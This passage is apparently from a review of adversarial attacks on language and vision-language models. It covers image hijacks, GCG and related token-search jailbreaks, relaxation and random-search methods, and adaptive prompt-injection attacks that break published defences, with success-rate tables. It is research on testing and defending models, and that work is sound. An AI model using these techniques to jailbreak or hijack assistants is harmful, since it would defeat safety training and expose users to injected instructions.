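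Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, ran a stricter test on a version of LLaVA built on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They limited how far each pixel could move from an ordinary picture, rounded the result to whole pixel values, and tested the attacks on questions that weren't used in the optimisation. For text they used GCG, which came out a month after Carlini and colleagues' paper, with 32 tokens. The attacks aimed to make the model write one exact sentence, copy the user's message into a command that would email it to the attacker, or answer harmful requests.

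| Attack | Exact sentence | Email the user's message | Answer harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, ε = 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Image, ε = 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Image, ε = 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Image, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Text (GCG), 32 tokens | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% |

On harmful requests, the gap nearly disappeared. GCG beat both the images with the 4/255 limit and those with no limit. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the unlimited images fitted the target too closely, so the model wrote the compliant opening words it had been pushed towards but then didn't answer the question.

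For the exact sentence, the gap came partly from scoring. Most replies to the GCG attack contained the sentence followed by extra tokens, but Bailey and colleagues counted only exact matches. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, under which the target can appear anywhere in the reply, GCG would have scored above 50%. The email command is stronger evidence for a real gap, because the text attack produced pieces of the command but never a working one.

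*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), first released in June 2023, gives a general reason to expect attacks to be stronger on images than on text. Qi, Huang and colleagues argue that image input is a weak link because it is continuous and has so many dimensions. By their count, a 224-by-224 picture, which fills 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, can take about 10^362,507 different values, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^128 sequences.

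The researchers tested the argument by optimising either a picture or 32 text tokens in the same positions, with the same loss and the same number of steps. The loss fell as the model became more likely to write a set of 66 hateful sentences. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss than a picture attack limited to ε = 16/255.

The difference in the model's behaviour was less clear. On requests about violence and crime, MiniGPT-4 complied 50% of the time with an ordinary picture, 80% with the limited adversarial picture and 24% with the adversarial text. On requests for disinformation, the text worked better than the limited picture, at 69% against 59%, though an unlimited picture reached 91%. On a standard set of 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, the text and the limited picture were about equal, at 55% and 54%, and the unlimited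 picture reached 66%. Qi and colleagues noted that better search methods for text might narrow the gap.

Carlini and colleagues' figures of 8% and 100% overstate how much harder text is to attack, because part of the difference came from the weakness of ARCA. Their image result holds up better. Bailey and colleagues still had success rates above 90% on two of three tasks at ε = 8/255, even with limits on the pixels, rounding and stricter scoring. GCG's 82% success rate strengthens the finding that a failed text attack in 2023 was poor evidence of a robust model.

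It was less certain how far these results applied to commercial systems. Carlini and colleagues couldn't test image input on GPT-4 or Google's Gemini because it wasn't yet publicly available. According to Qi and colleagues, OpenAI cited their work in its safety report on GPT-4's image input, confirmed similar attacks in private testing and added protections. Attacks made without the target model's weights had mixed results. Pictures that Qi and colleagues optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's share of toxic replies from 9% to 18%, but Bailey and colleagues' images meant to make a model write an exact sentence never worked on a model they hadn't been optimised for, even when they were trained on two models at once.

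### Instructions inside pictures and sounds

An attacker who wants to take over someone else's assistant would rather plant an instruction than a swear word. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) tried to plant instructions in LLaVA and in PandaGPT, an open model that also accepts sound. Writing the instruction visibly in the picture or speaking it in the recording didn't work on either model.

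Next they tried to make the encoder turn a picture into the same vectors as the written instruction, but this also failed. The image encoder and the text embedding table came from separately trained models, and no picture produced vectors close enough to those of the text. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole picture or recording into one vector the size of a single token's embedding, which leaves little room for a sentence.

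Ordinary gradient descent on the model's output did work. The attackers optimised the picture or recording until the model's first reply said it would follow their instruction. That reply stayed in the conversation, so the model kept obeying the instruction, for example by talking like a pirate, while still answering questions about the picture. The user could read the instruction in the first reply, so the attack wasn't hidden. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit on how much the picture or recording could change, and they reported examples without success rates, so their work shows only that such attacks are possible.

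Bailey and colleagues made an image that affected LLaVA in the same way as a written instruction, without copying the instruction's vectors. They put the instruction before each of thousands of ordinary prompts and recorded the probabilities that LLaVA gave to its output tokens. They then optimised the image until it produced nearly the same probabilities without the instruction. The instruction in their test stated that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome.

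With the best picture, which had no limit on its pixels, the model's answers were consistent with the move on 85% of the test questions, including ones about nearby rivers and landmarks. The rate was 40% at ε = 32/255 and 5% at 8/255, while the written instruction itself worked every time. Yet at 8/255, other pictures could make the model output an exact sentence 99% of the time, so pictures were much better at forcing fixed words than at changing how the model answered in general.

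An attacker who controls only part of what an assistant sees, such as one image on a web page, has a harder task. Bailey and colleagues got the exact sentence 95% of the time with a square patch of adversarial pixels that stayed in a fixed place and covered 7% of the picture. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover 51% of the picture to reach 98%.

### The conjecture about text

Carlini and colleagues ended by conjecturing that a better text attack might get harmful output from a language model despite its safety training. They thought so because the image attacks showed that some sequences of input vectors make these models produce harmful output, and because existing text attacks missed solutions in the GPT-2 test cases.

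The first reason doesn't quite apply to text, because images can give a language model vectors that no typed text would. Bagdasaryan and colleagues couldn't get images to match the vectors of written text, and neither could Bailey and colleagues. This suggests that the vectors behind successful image attacks may be quite unlike those of any sentence. So harmful image vectors could exist even if no string of tokens has the same effect.

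Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't prove the conjecture, but GCG, an attack of the kind they had predicted, soon followed. With 32 optimised tokens, it got Bailey and colleagues' version of LLaVA to answer 82% of harmful requests.

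## July 2023–2026: Searching for text token by token

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the text attack that Bailey and colleagues ran against LLaVA. GCG adds a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to the user's request. It then changes the suffix to raise the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request. The method largely combines earlier techniques. HotFlip had ranked swaps by their gradients, and AutoPrompt, from 2020, had also tested several top-ranked swaps on the model.

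The target opening also repeats the request. Image attacks had often succeeded with a single target token, but Zou and colleagues worried that a text suffix could get one agreeable word from the model by asking for something else, such as a joke.

### One step of GCG

Each step of the search has five parts:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position. This gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
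2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens whose slopes promise the largest fall in the loss.
3. Build 512 candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one token, at a random position, replaced by a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 candidates and calculate the true loss of each.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again.

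Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens and ran 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. Each suffix allows 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single swaps. At each step, GCG shortlists 5,120 of these and tests 512, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps. A full run tests 256,000 suffixes, which is fewer than the number of single swaps from its starting point.

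GCG also changes only one token per step, so 500 steps allow an average of 25 changes at each position. A PGD step on an image changes every pixel at once.

In the published algorithm, the best of the 512 candidates replaces the current suffix even if the candidate has a higher loss. The loss can therefore rise for a few steps before it falls.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in the third part. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and runs its whole batch of tests there, whereas GCG spreads the batch over all positions. With the same number of tests per step, this change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on the task of making Vicuna, the chatbot that had resisted ARCA, output exact strings.

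### Why the slope only ranks the swaps

A PGD step typically changes a pixel by less than a hundredth of its range, but a token swap changes two entries of the one-hot vector by their whole range. Over a change that large, the gradient can give a badly wrong estimate of how the loss will change.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the loss is 2 with the current token, A, and let s be how far the input has moved from A towards another token, so that s = 0.4 means a mixture of 0.6 of A and 0.4 of the other. Suppose the loss on the way to token B is

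L(s) = 2 − 3s + 4s²

and the loss on the way to token C is

L(s) = 2 + 0.5s − 1.5s²

The slope towards B is −3 at the start. It predicts a loss of 1.97 after moving 1% of the way to B, which is almost exactly right. For the full swap it predicts −1, which is impossible because this loss can't be negative, and the true loss is 3. The slope towards C is +0.5, which suggests that C would raise the loss, but swapping it in would cut the loss from 2 to 1. Ranking by slope puts B ahead of C. Testing B would reveal that it raises the loss, but GCG might never test C.

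Measurements suggest that real rankings are about this unreliable. *ADAPT* (2026) examined GCG's shortlists on a related task, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. The swaps that lowered the loss were spread almost evenly over the ranks in the shortlist, so a token near the top was barely more likely to help than one near the bottom. When the researchers drew candidates without gradients, the tokens with the best slopes accounted for more than their share of improvements, but many improvements came from tokens in the middle of the ranking.

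So the gradient helps somewhat, but much of the attack's success comes from the testing in step 4. *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes the large batches in AutoPrompt and GCG as a way to make up for inaccurate gradients. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) skips the backward pass and uses a linear map to predict the gradient from a forward pass. The prediction can be rough because the attack still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep.

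### What GCG achieved

Zou and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In one, the model had to write an exact harmful string, 16 tokens long on average, and the attacker's 20 tokens were the entire user message. In the other, the attacker's tokens followed a harmful request, and any reasonable attempt to carry out the request counted as a success. They ran 100 trials of each kind on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and the Llama 2 chat model. PEZ is an earlier method that rounds its solution to real tokens at every step.

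| Method | Vicuna, exact string | Vicuna, harmful request | Llama 2, exact string | Llama 2, harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

Only a month after ARCA had mostly failed on Vicuna, AutoPrompt, which was three years old, got it to answer 95% of harmful requests.

GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests. It adds up the gradients and losses over the requests, and brings in a new request only after the suffix works on the earlier ones. A suffix optimised on 25 requests got Llama 2 to answer 88% of them, and 84% of 100 other requests.

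Those rates are higher than the 56% that GCG reached when it tailored a separate suffix to each request. The two sets of requests weren't the same, but the difference in rates is large. GCG probably missed a working suffix of the same length for many of the requests on which the tailored search failed.

Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on some commercial ones. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each of 388 requests and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate was 87% on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2% on Claude 2. On GPT-3.5, the best individual suffix worked on 47% of requests, and three suffixes joined into one worked on 80%. The rates on OpenAI's models may be high because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Running the search for longer eventually made the suffixes transfer less well,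 which suggests they had begun to fit the peculiarities of the open models.

### Mixing tokens and rounding them

Zou and colleagues also observed informally that attacking the models became relatively trivial when they optimised the suffix's embeddings directly, without requiring them to match real tokens. The model and the goal were the same, so the difficulty came from requiring the suffix to be text. The optimised embeddings usually matched no tokens, so they usually could not be entered into a public chatbot, which accepts only text.

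An attacker can also try optimising mixtures of tokens and then rounding them to whole tokens, a strategy called continuous relaxation. GBDA used this strategy and failed almost completely, as the table shows. In the made-up example, the best mixture of A and B is at s = 0.375, where the loss is about 1.44, compared with 2 for A alone and 3 for B alone. Rounding to the nearest whole token gives A again, which brings the loss back to 2. In a real suffix this can happen at every position, and the rounding errors affect one another.

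In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) made relaxation work by controlling this error during the search. Each position has one weight for each token in the vocabulary, and these weights must be at least zero and add up to 1. A 20-token suffix with a 32,000-token vocabulary therefore has 640,000 weights, and gradient descent can change all of them in every step, as it does with pixels.

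After each step, the attack adjusts the weights so that none are negative and they add up to 1 at each position. Suppose a step leaves one position with weights of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 on four tokens. The attack subtracts the same constant from every weight and sets negative results to zero, choosing the constant so that the new weights add up to 1. Here the constant is 0.1, which leaves 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. This operation, called projection onto the simplex, tends to remove tokens from the mixture. A second projection moves the weights closer to a single token. The attack then takes the heaviest token at each position, runs the model on the resulting text, and saves the best text so far.

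On Vicuna, this attack succeeded on 87% of requests after an average of 60 seconds of computing per request, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. It ran 25 requests in parallel and took about 28 steps a second, while GCG took 0.3. Geisler and colleagues report that it needs up to ten times less computing for the same result.

The advantage in speed is much larger than the advantage in results because most of the steps don't improve the rounded text. In one run on Falcon, another open model, the projections narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about ten. Even so, the attack sometimes took many steps to find a better prompt. Geisler and colleagues concluded that effective text is much harder to find than effective mixtures. The second projection, added to reduce the rounding error, lowered the final loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, which is within the margin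 of error.

Later methods push the mixtures toward single tokens during optimization, so that less is lost in rounding. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, call this loss the projection gap. Their attack lets the mixtures range widely at first, then gradually forces them toward single tokens. It ran 33 times as fast as GCG on Llama 2 and succeeded more often, though larger models resisted it with the computing power the researchers had available. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) instead adds a penalty to the loss function that grows as a mixture moves away from its rounded version.

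Even after rounding, the tokens may change, because the attacker sends text and the tokenizer splits it into tokens again. If the search chooses the tokens "th" and "e" side by side, the tokenizer may turn them into the single token "the", so the model receives a different input from the one the attack tested. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) handles this by converting each rounded solution to text and back to tokens as part of the attack.

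### Random changes and handwritten prompts

If an attack succeeds mostly by testing swaps, it might not need the gradient. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) replaced the gradient with random search. The attack changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at random and keeps the change if it makes the model's reply more likely to start with an agreeable word. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, only its next-token probabilities, which OpenAI had offered to paying developers since December 2023.

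"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" tested its attack on 50 harmful requests and counted a success only if GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave the reply the top score. The attack placed each request inside a fixed, handwritten prompt template. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the template alone never worked, and adding a suffix found by random search raised the success rate to 50%. Starting each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. Earlier work had reported 54% for GCG on the same model.

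How much the search added to the template varied by model. On GPT-3.5, the template alone had a 100% success rate. On GPT-4 Turbo, the template alone reached 28%, and the full attack reached 96%. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the template and random search together reached only 12%. A second handwritten prompt, which included an example of the behaviour the attacker wanted, reached 90% on R2D2 without any search.

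Andriushchenko and colleagues achieved these rates by adapting the attack to each model and allowing up to ten restarts, although one was usually enough. A reply could get the judge's top score and still be useless to an attacker. OpenAI's interface returned slightly different probabilities for identical queries, which made the search less efficient. Anthropic withheld the probabilities, so the attackers had to try suffixes they had optimised on GPT-4. These worked for 98% of requests to Claude 3 Haiku and none to Claude 3 Opus.

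Random search can succeed in a space of 10⁹⁰ strings only if helpful changes are fairly common. ADAPT's measurements also suggest that they are, as does the 2023 brute-force test, in which random guessing could have beaten ARCA.

Prior knowledge can also shrink the search space. Andriushchenko and colleagues won a competition to recover secret trigger phrases that the organisers had trained into five copies of Llama 2. They compared the copies' embedding tables and kept only tokens whose embeddings had changed unusually much, expecting that training on the trigger would have changed them. For four of the five models, this cut the candidates from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. The number of possible five-token phrases fell from about 10²² to less than a billion, few enough for random search to make good progress.

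Another way to replace the gradient is to let a language model propose the swaps. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) used a model that fills gaps in text, so that the suggested tokens fit the words around them. They wanted to avoid the gibberish that GCG produces, which a simple filter can reject because a language model rates it as very improbable. They report higher success rates and fewer detections than the attacks they compared it with. Their method still needs the target model's probabilities to choose among the proposals.

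### Fifteen tokens to force ten

By 2026 there were dozens of text attacks, and it was hard to tell which was best. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) attributes this to how researchers had compared them. Each new version of GCG used its own models, prompts and loss, so a better result might not have come from the search itself. Ben-Tov and Sharif rebuilt more than 15 methods in one framework, covering gradient-guided swaps, relaxations and searches without gradients. When they compared 14 of these with equal computing, some little-used methods did better than the usual choices.

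*Claudini* (2026) used coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to search for better methods. The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It received the code and results of 33 published attacks, then repeatedly wrote a new attack, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, and used the score to plan the next, but it never wrote the attack text itself.

In the test, the researchers drew ten tokens at random from the vocabulary, and the attack had to find 15 tokens that would make the model write exactly those ten. The model received no other context, and the task contained no harmful requests. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a method can only do well by searching well.

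This task is useful because a solution is known to exist. The attacker has 15 tokens, enough for the ten target tokens and a five-token instruction to repeat them. A large loss therefore means the search failed to find a solution. The table gives the average loss on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, for the targets the agents practised on and for others they hadn't seen.

| Method | Practice targets | Unseen targets |
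|---|---|---|
| Strongest published method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same method after automatic tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best method from GPT-5.5, without a shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best method from Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Best method from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5's shortcut | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The strongest published method, with its original settings, ended with a loss about 15 times as high as the best agent-written methods reached on unseen targets. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, found the shortcut in the last row within eight attempts, which was to start the search with the target tokens already in the input. The researchers left it out of the main comparison because it didn't improve the search, but it confirms that inputs with a loss near zero existed.

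These figures are limited evidence because the agents practised on only five targets and the losses varied a lot from target to target. The agents also depended on having published ideas, which their best methods mostly combined and retuned. Claude Opus 4.6 got the loss on the practice targets down to 0.12 with the full library, but only to 2.12 when it started with just GCG and an internet connection. Such fast progress from recombination suggests that text search in early 2026 was still far from its limit.

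The researchers then tested the methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 that Meta trained to ignore instructions in text from untrusted sources. None of the methods had been built for this model. In each of 50 trials, the user gave the model an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled a passage of untrusted text, including 20 optimised tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote one fixed word instead of doing the task. The best published method, after tuning, succeeded in 82% of the trials, and the best methods from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded in all of them.

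The attacker needed the model's weights, and forcing one word is far simpler than taking over an agent. Still, anyone who had tested Meta-SecAlign-70B with the best earlier methods would have concluded that it stopped almost a fifth of attacks that better search could get through.

### Text that people and models write

Attackers don't have to search token by token. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They chose from four kinds of attack. The first followed gradients. The second, the learned attack, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attack text, scoring its attempts by the target's responses. The third was an evolutionary search, which kept the best texts in a pool and had a language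 model suggest changes to them. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

For each defence, the researchers picked the automated attack that they thought most likely to work.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
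| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Learned; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | Learned | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Learned | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Search | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | Search | 71% |
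| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret dummy task | Learned | Every attempt got past the check |

The rates aren't comparable from row to row because the researchers used each defence's own test and gave the attacks different amounts of help. For example, the attacks on the detectors received the detector's confidence score as feedback, and the attack on MELON reached 76% before the researchers gave it a description of the defence.

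Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of prewritten attacks succeeded on a set of agent tasks. The search attack raised the success rate to 96% on the same kind of tasks. Its texts were readable English, such as a notice claiming that the attacker's task was a required step in the user's task. Such a message doesn't depend on unusual tokens, so a filter that looks for gibberish would let it through.

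On a selected set of tasks and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. Working attacks therefore existed in the 31% of cases where the algorithm found none. This compares one algorithm with the best efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical attacker would beat the algorithm.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text still too unreliable to recommend for general testing, even though one had a 96% success rate against RPO. They write that PGD and similar programs break the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than any person could, but that people still do better than programs against language models.

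A defence can therefore withstand a gradient attack on text and still be weak. Data Sentinel's developers had tested it with GCG and found that it missed almost no attacks, but the learned attack got past it with a paragraph that redefined the model's task in plain words.

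## From December 2023: Measuring how much control each kind of input gives

By 2026, text attacks could get a model to answer most harmful requests, but they usually took much more computation than attacks through pictures. There are three common explanations for the difference. A picture gives the attacker more numbers to adjust. The gradient predicts the effect of a small change to a pixel fairly well, so an attacker can build up a large effect in many small steps, but it predicts the effect of swapping one token for another poorly. A picture can also give the language model input vectors that no text would produce.

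These explanations overlap but make different predictions. If the number of input values matters, control should grow in proportion to it. If small steps matter, an attacker who can make small changes should succeed even without the model's gradients. If the unusual vectors matter, replacing each one with the vector of the nearest real token should stop the attack.

### Output tokens per embedding

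*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) tested the first prediction by changing a language model's embeddings directly, without an image encoder. The attacker could add any vector, however large, to the embeddings of the first *a* tokens of a random context, and tried to make the model write an exact sequence of *t* random tokens.

Short targets nearly always worked and long ones nearly always failed. Fort called the length at which half the attacks succeeded t_max, and found that it grew in proportion to the number of attacked embeddings:

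t_max = κ · a

The table gives κ, the number of output tokens that one attacked embedding controls, for the eight models in the test. Pythia is a family of open models from EleutherAI, a research group, and the Phi models come from Microsoft. The last column, χ, is the number of input bits the attacker must control to determine one bit of output.

| Model | Numbers per embedding | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
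| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

The count of numbers clearly matters within one model. Fort also let the attacker change only a fraction *f* of the numbers in each embedding, or required one change to work on *n* different contexts with *n* different targets. Both restrictions fitted the same law:

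t_max = κ · f · a / n

Suppose the attacker controls half the numbers in one Pythia-1.4B embedding, and the same change must work on four contexts. The law gives 128 × 0.5 / 4 = 16 tokens of output for each context.

Across models, the size of an embedding is a rougher guide to how many tokens it can control. Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 all have 2,048 numbers per embedding, but one embedding controls three times as many tokens in Pythia-1.4B as in Phi-1. Fort describes χ as remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25. That fits the Pythia models, but Phi-1's χ is twice the top of that range.

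The attacked embedding didn't have to be close to the output. On Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens between it and the output made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens, one embedding still controlled about eight output tokens. Text attacks had been much more sensitive to position. ARCA, for example, nearly always failed on LLaMA when its tokens came before the user's question.

All eight models were small (33 million to 2.8 billion parameters), and none was a chatbot with safety training. A larger limitation is that the attacker could change the embeddings by any amount. Fort left size-limited changes, the usual kind in image attacks, to future work. So κ applies to an attacker with full control of a vector, which is more control than an image gives.

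Later experiments on larger models found even more control. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same method to compress text rather than attack a model. They put one trainable vector in front of a text and adjusted it until the model predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens correctly. On Llama-3.1-8B, this worked with a single vector for up to 1,568 tokens of natural text, or 792 tokens of random words.

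A vector can store a longer passage of natural text than of random words because the model can predict some of the natural text unaided. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text, and found that the amount hardly depended on the text. On Llama-3.2-1B it was about 2,120 bits for old books and 2,265 for random words. The vector takes up 32,768 bits, so each bit of output required about 15 bits of input, close to Fort's figures for Pythia. Sixteen vectors stored 7,168 tokens on the same model, somewhat less than 16 times what one vector could store.

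In those tests the model also read the earlier words of the text as it went along. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed that help by giving the model one trained vector followed by repeated copies of a second, and reading every output token from a single pass. Llama-3.1-8B still produced up to 724 tokens of natural text or 512 tokens of random words, so the two vectors must have held the whole text.

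### Counting the bits

Fort's explanation for the law starts from the amount of information on each side. An embedding has *d* numbers stored at *p* bits each, so an attacker who controls *a* embeddings controls *a·d·p* bits. A token from a vocabulary of *V* entries carries log₂V bits, so a target of *t* tokens carries *t*·log₂V. If every output bit costs χ input bits, the longest target satisfies

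a · d · p = χ · t_max · log₂V

and dividing through gives

κ = d · p / (χ · log₂V)

For Pythia-70M, an embedding has 512 dimensions of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, and a token from its vocabulary of 50,304 carries 15.6 bits. If one input bit could fix one output bit, an embedding would control 525 tokens. It controlled 24.2 tokens, so χ, the number of input bits needed to control one output bit, is 525 / 24.2, or 21.7.

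Fort then attacked the same model through text. The attack replaced the first tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the best. It needed 11.7 tokens to force one random output token half the time, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four. Averaged over these results, one input token controlled about 0.12 of an output token. Input and output tokens carry the same number of bits, so χ is 1 / 0.12, or about 8.3.

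An embedding therefore controlled about 200 times as much output as a token did, and it holds 525 times as many bits. Fort argues that the two attacks are similar after adjusting for the number of bits, and that tokenization defends a model by taking most of those bits away from the attacker. The bit count predicts the gap to within a factor of 2.6, which is good for such a simple theory.

But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 21.7 assumes that all 16 bits of each number matter. Fort thinks the model very likely doesn't use them all. If it used only six, χ for embeddings would be 8.1 and the two attacks would match almost exactly, whereas counting 32 bits would double the mismatch. Nobody measured how many bits the model uses, so the theory could be off by a good deal and still seem to fit the results.

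The text search was also weak because it went over the positions once and never revised an earlier choice. A better search would need fewer than eight input tokens for each output token. On *Claudini*'s random-target task, the attacks had 15 input tokens to force ten output tokens, and the best nearly did, though on a much larger model. If that ratio of 1.5 input tokens per output token held on Pythia-70M, χ for text would be 1.5, and text would be about 14 times as efficient per bit as embeddings, instead of 2.6 times.

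Fort suggests that text might be more efficient because the model learned to predict tokens from other tokens, not from arbitrary vectors. If so, an unusual vector gives less control per bit than ordinary text, but embedding attacks are still stronger because they have so many more bits.

With text, an attacker can't reliably force a random output that has more tokens than the input, however good the search. An attacker with 20 tokens can write 50,304²⁰ different inputs, and each produces one output if the model always picks its most probable token. There are 50,304 times as many possible 21-token outputs, so at most one in 50,304 of them can be produced. By contrast, an attacker who controlled one Pythia embedding could force between 24 and 128 tokens.

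### How much of a picture's capacity reaches the model

By the same count, a picture appears far more powerful than a suffix. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 50,304 carries 20 × 15.6, or about 312 bits. A 224 by 224 picture whose colour values can each move up to eight levels either way carries 150,528 × 4.09, or about 615,000 bits. At Pythia-70M's rate of 21.7 input bits per output bit, that would be enough to determine about 1,800 output tokens.

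An attacker can't use all of those bits, because the language model receives only what the encoder passes on. Gemma 3's encoder averages its patch vectors in groups of 16, so changes that cancel within a group disappear. PandaGPT's encoder reduces a whole picture to a single vector. Encoders also learn to give similar pictures similar vectors, and most of the pictures within the budget differ only by faint noise. Counting them as separate messages assumes that the encoder gives them different vectors.

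Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the change matters more than the number of possible pictures. Raising their limit on the change from 2/255 to 4/255 increases the options for each colour value from five to nine, which adds only 37% to the number of bits, whatever the size of the picture. Yet the share of attacks that produced an exact sentence rose from 0% to 94%.

The linear argument fits this better. Under this argument, doubling the limit doubles the largest possible shift in the output, and an image attack succeeds once it can shift the encoder's output far enough in a useful direction. The number of available pictures doesn't matter much.

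The number of colour values still matters, because the push is a sum over all of them. But Fort's law doesn't predict how much control an attacker gets from a limited change to a picture. Finding that out would require measuring t_max through an encoder at several values of ε.

### Small steps without gradients

PGD requires that the attacker can change a picture slightly and calculate the slope for every colour value. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) presents ZO-SPSA, an attack that also makes small changes but estimates the slopes by running the model on two nearly identical pictures instead of calculating them.

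At each step, the attacker draws a random pattern of noise Δ, with one value for each colour value, and scales it down by a tiny factor *h*. The attacker adds the noise to the picture for one run and subtracts it for the other, and then compares the two losses. The estimated slope for colour value *i* is

gᵢ = [L(x + hΔ) − L(x − hΔ)] / (2hΔᵢ)

The numerator is the same for every colour value, so two runs give only one measurement, the change in loss along one random direction. The attack then takes a PGD step using only the sign of each gᵢ. In effect, it tries a random pattern, checks whether adding or subtracting it lowers the loss, and moves every colour value accordingly.

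This estimate is very noisy. If every colour value in a 224 by 224 picture mattered equally, one step based on it would on average make about one six-hundredth of the progress of a step that used the true signs. The estimate is possible only because the loss responds smoothly to a tiny change. Text has no equivalent, because running the model on a swapped token shows only the effect of that swap.

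With no limit on the change to the picture, ZO-SPSA got InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model built on Vicuna, to comply with 83% of 100 harmful requests that the researchers hadn't used in the optimisation. The rates were 73% on LLaVA and 60% on MiniGPT-4. The researchers judged the replies by hand.

Guan and colleagues also compared ZO-SPSA with Qi and colleagues' attack, which uses the true gradient. On MiniGPT-4, with no limit on how much the pictures could be changed, the two attacks' success rates differed by at most four percentage points in all four categories of request. ZO-SPSA used ten times as many steps and took six to eight times as long on the three models, though it needed less memory.

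This suggests that image attacks are possible without gradients, though gradients make them faster. Andriushchenko and colleagues also succeeded in attacking text models after replacing GCG's gradient with random changes, with the help of a handwritten prompt. The gap between images and text remains when neither attacker has gradients, so it probably comes from the inputs themselves.

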